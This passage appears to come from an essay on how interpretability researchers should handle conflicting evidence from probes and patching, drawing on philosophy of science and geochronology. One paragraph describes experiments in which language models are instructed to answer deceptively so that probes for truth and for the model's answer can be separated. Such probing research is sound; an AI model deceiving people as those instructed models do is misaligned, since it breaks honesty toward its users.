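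Geologists also looked for errors in the uranium-lead method. Some crystals lose lead, which makes them appear too young, so they adopted a better chemical treatment to remove the damaged parts. Other crystals form tens or hundreds of thousands of years before an eruption, which makes the eruption appear too old. The discovery of these older crystals led to new research on magma.

The geologists could have removed the conflict by adjusting the argon-argon method to match the uranium-lead dates. Bokulich points out that the methods would then no longer be independent, so later agreement between them would be weaker evidence.

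The same can happen with interpretability methods. The small angle between the ridge and DAS directions is not fully independent evidence, because Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the same loss that DAS minimises. Tuning a single number can hardly explain such a close match in 4,096 dimensions, but tuning many settings this way could.

Researchers can also create a disagreement on purpose. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, models judged factual statements after an instruction to be truthful, deceptive or neutral. If a model follows the truthful instruction correctly, its answer matches the truth, so researchers can't tell which of the two a probe detects. Under the deceptive instruction, the answer and the truth are opposites. A probe for truth and a probe for the model's answer should then disagree, and if they don't, at least one is mislabeled.

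### Conflicts that teach little

Many conflicts are uninformative because one method almost always gives a positive result. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, probes decoded the concept in 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%). Many of the concepts depend on the same digits, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the model represents that particular concept.

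Suppose the models used the information in only 162 of these cases, and probes could decode it in all 162. A successful probe would raise the probability of use from 10% to only 11%. A perfect patching experiment would find no effect in the other 1,283 decodable cases, so the two methods would appear to conflict in 79% of all cases. Almost all of these conflicts would only confirm that decodable information is often unused.

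Serious conflicts can remain unresolved. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, distinguishes inconsistent results, which support opposite answers, from incongruent ones, which researchers can compare only with further assumptions. In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads through close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft suggested that it spreads through the air. Health authorities had to choose masks for hospital staff without an agreed way to combine the evidence. Philosophers call a result robust if several independent methods support it, and Stegenga argues that in such cases robustness is "worse than useless", because the variety of methods is the source of the problem. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness still has an important role as an aim of inquiry. This may be a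 good reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't help health authorities who have to choose masks before the conflict is resolved.

Wimsatt is more optimistic. He considers explaining disagreements and using them to recalibrate instruments part of the method. But he also notes that most scientific theories contain inconsistencies that scientists could usually resolve if they knew which of several plausible assumptions to give up. Hudson would rely on the most reliable method available and collect independent evidence about which method that is. Stegenga objects that ignoring the weaker methods throws away evidence. Suppose a strong method detects use 95% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 5%. A negative result from it lowers the probability of use from 0.5 to 0.05. A positive result from one of the weaker methods described earlier then raises it to 0.14, which is still low but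 almost three times as high.

An unresolved conflict can at least give researchers a reason not to choose an answer yet. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin considers three methods for choosing among three possible answers. One method is always right and the other two give random answers, but nobody knows which is which. Picking a method at random gives the right answer 56% of the time. All three methods disagree in 22% of cases. The disagreement doesn't show which method to trust, and picking one of the answers is then right only a third of the time, so Trpin recommends withholding judgement. If researchers do this and otherwise accept the majority's answer, they are right in 71% of the cases they decide.

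### Which conflicts become known

The best-known conflicts in interpretability may make disagreement seem to lead to discoveries more often than it does. A paper that explains why two methods disagreed is easier to write and publish than one that reports an unexplained mismatch. Suppose researchers encounter 100 conflicts and explain 20 of them. If they publish 80% of the explained conflicts and 5% of the others, the literature will contain 16 explained conflicts and 4 unexplained ones. Readers will then find an explanation for 80% of published conflicts, even though researchers explained only 20% of those they encountered.

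Stegenga objects to relying on famous cases of agreement because historians and philosophers tend to study successes, where agreement is easy to see in retrospect. The same objection applies to a history of fruitful disagreements. Withholding judgement can make this selection problem worse because, as Trpin acknowledges, researchers who discard inconclusive results may leave a biased set for others to combine.

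Some unexplained conflicts do get published. Nobody has established why attribution patching and exact patching gave almost unrelated results in the robot model π0.5, or why exact patching ranked the edges of a planted circuit worse than chance. But these examples don't show how many similar conflicts researchers have abandoned.

Researchers may also dismiss a conflict too quickly. According to a historical study that Stegenga and Menon cite, biologists attributed some conflicting evidence about mesosomes to differences in experimental setup, while treating the evidence that agreed as proof.

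Studies that choose their cases in advance are less vulnerable to this kind of selection. The comparison of SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, for example, included cases where SAE features didn't help as well as cases where they did. But such studies measure how often methods give different results, not how often researchers learn something by investigating the difference. To measure that, researchers would have to list their comparisons in advance and report the outcome of every disagreement, including those they never explained.
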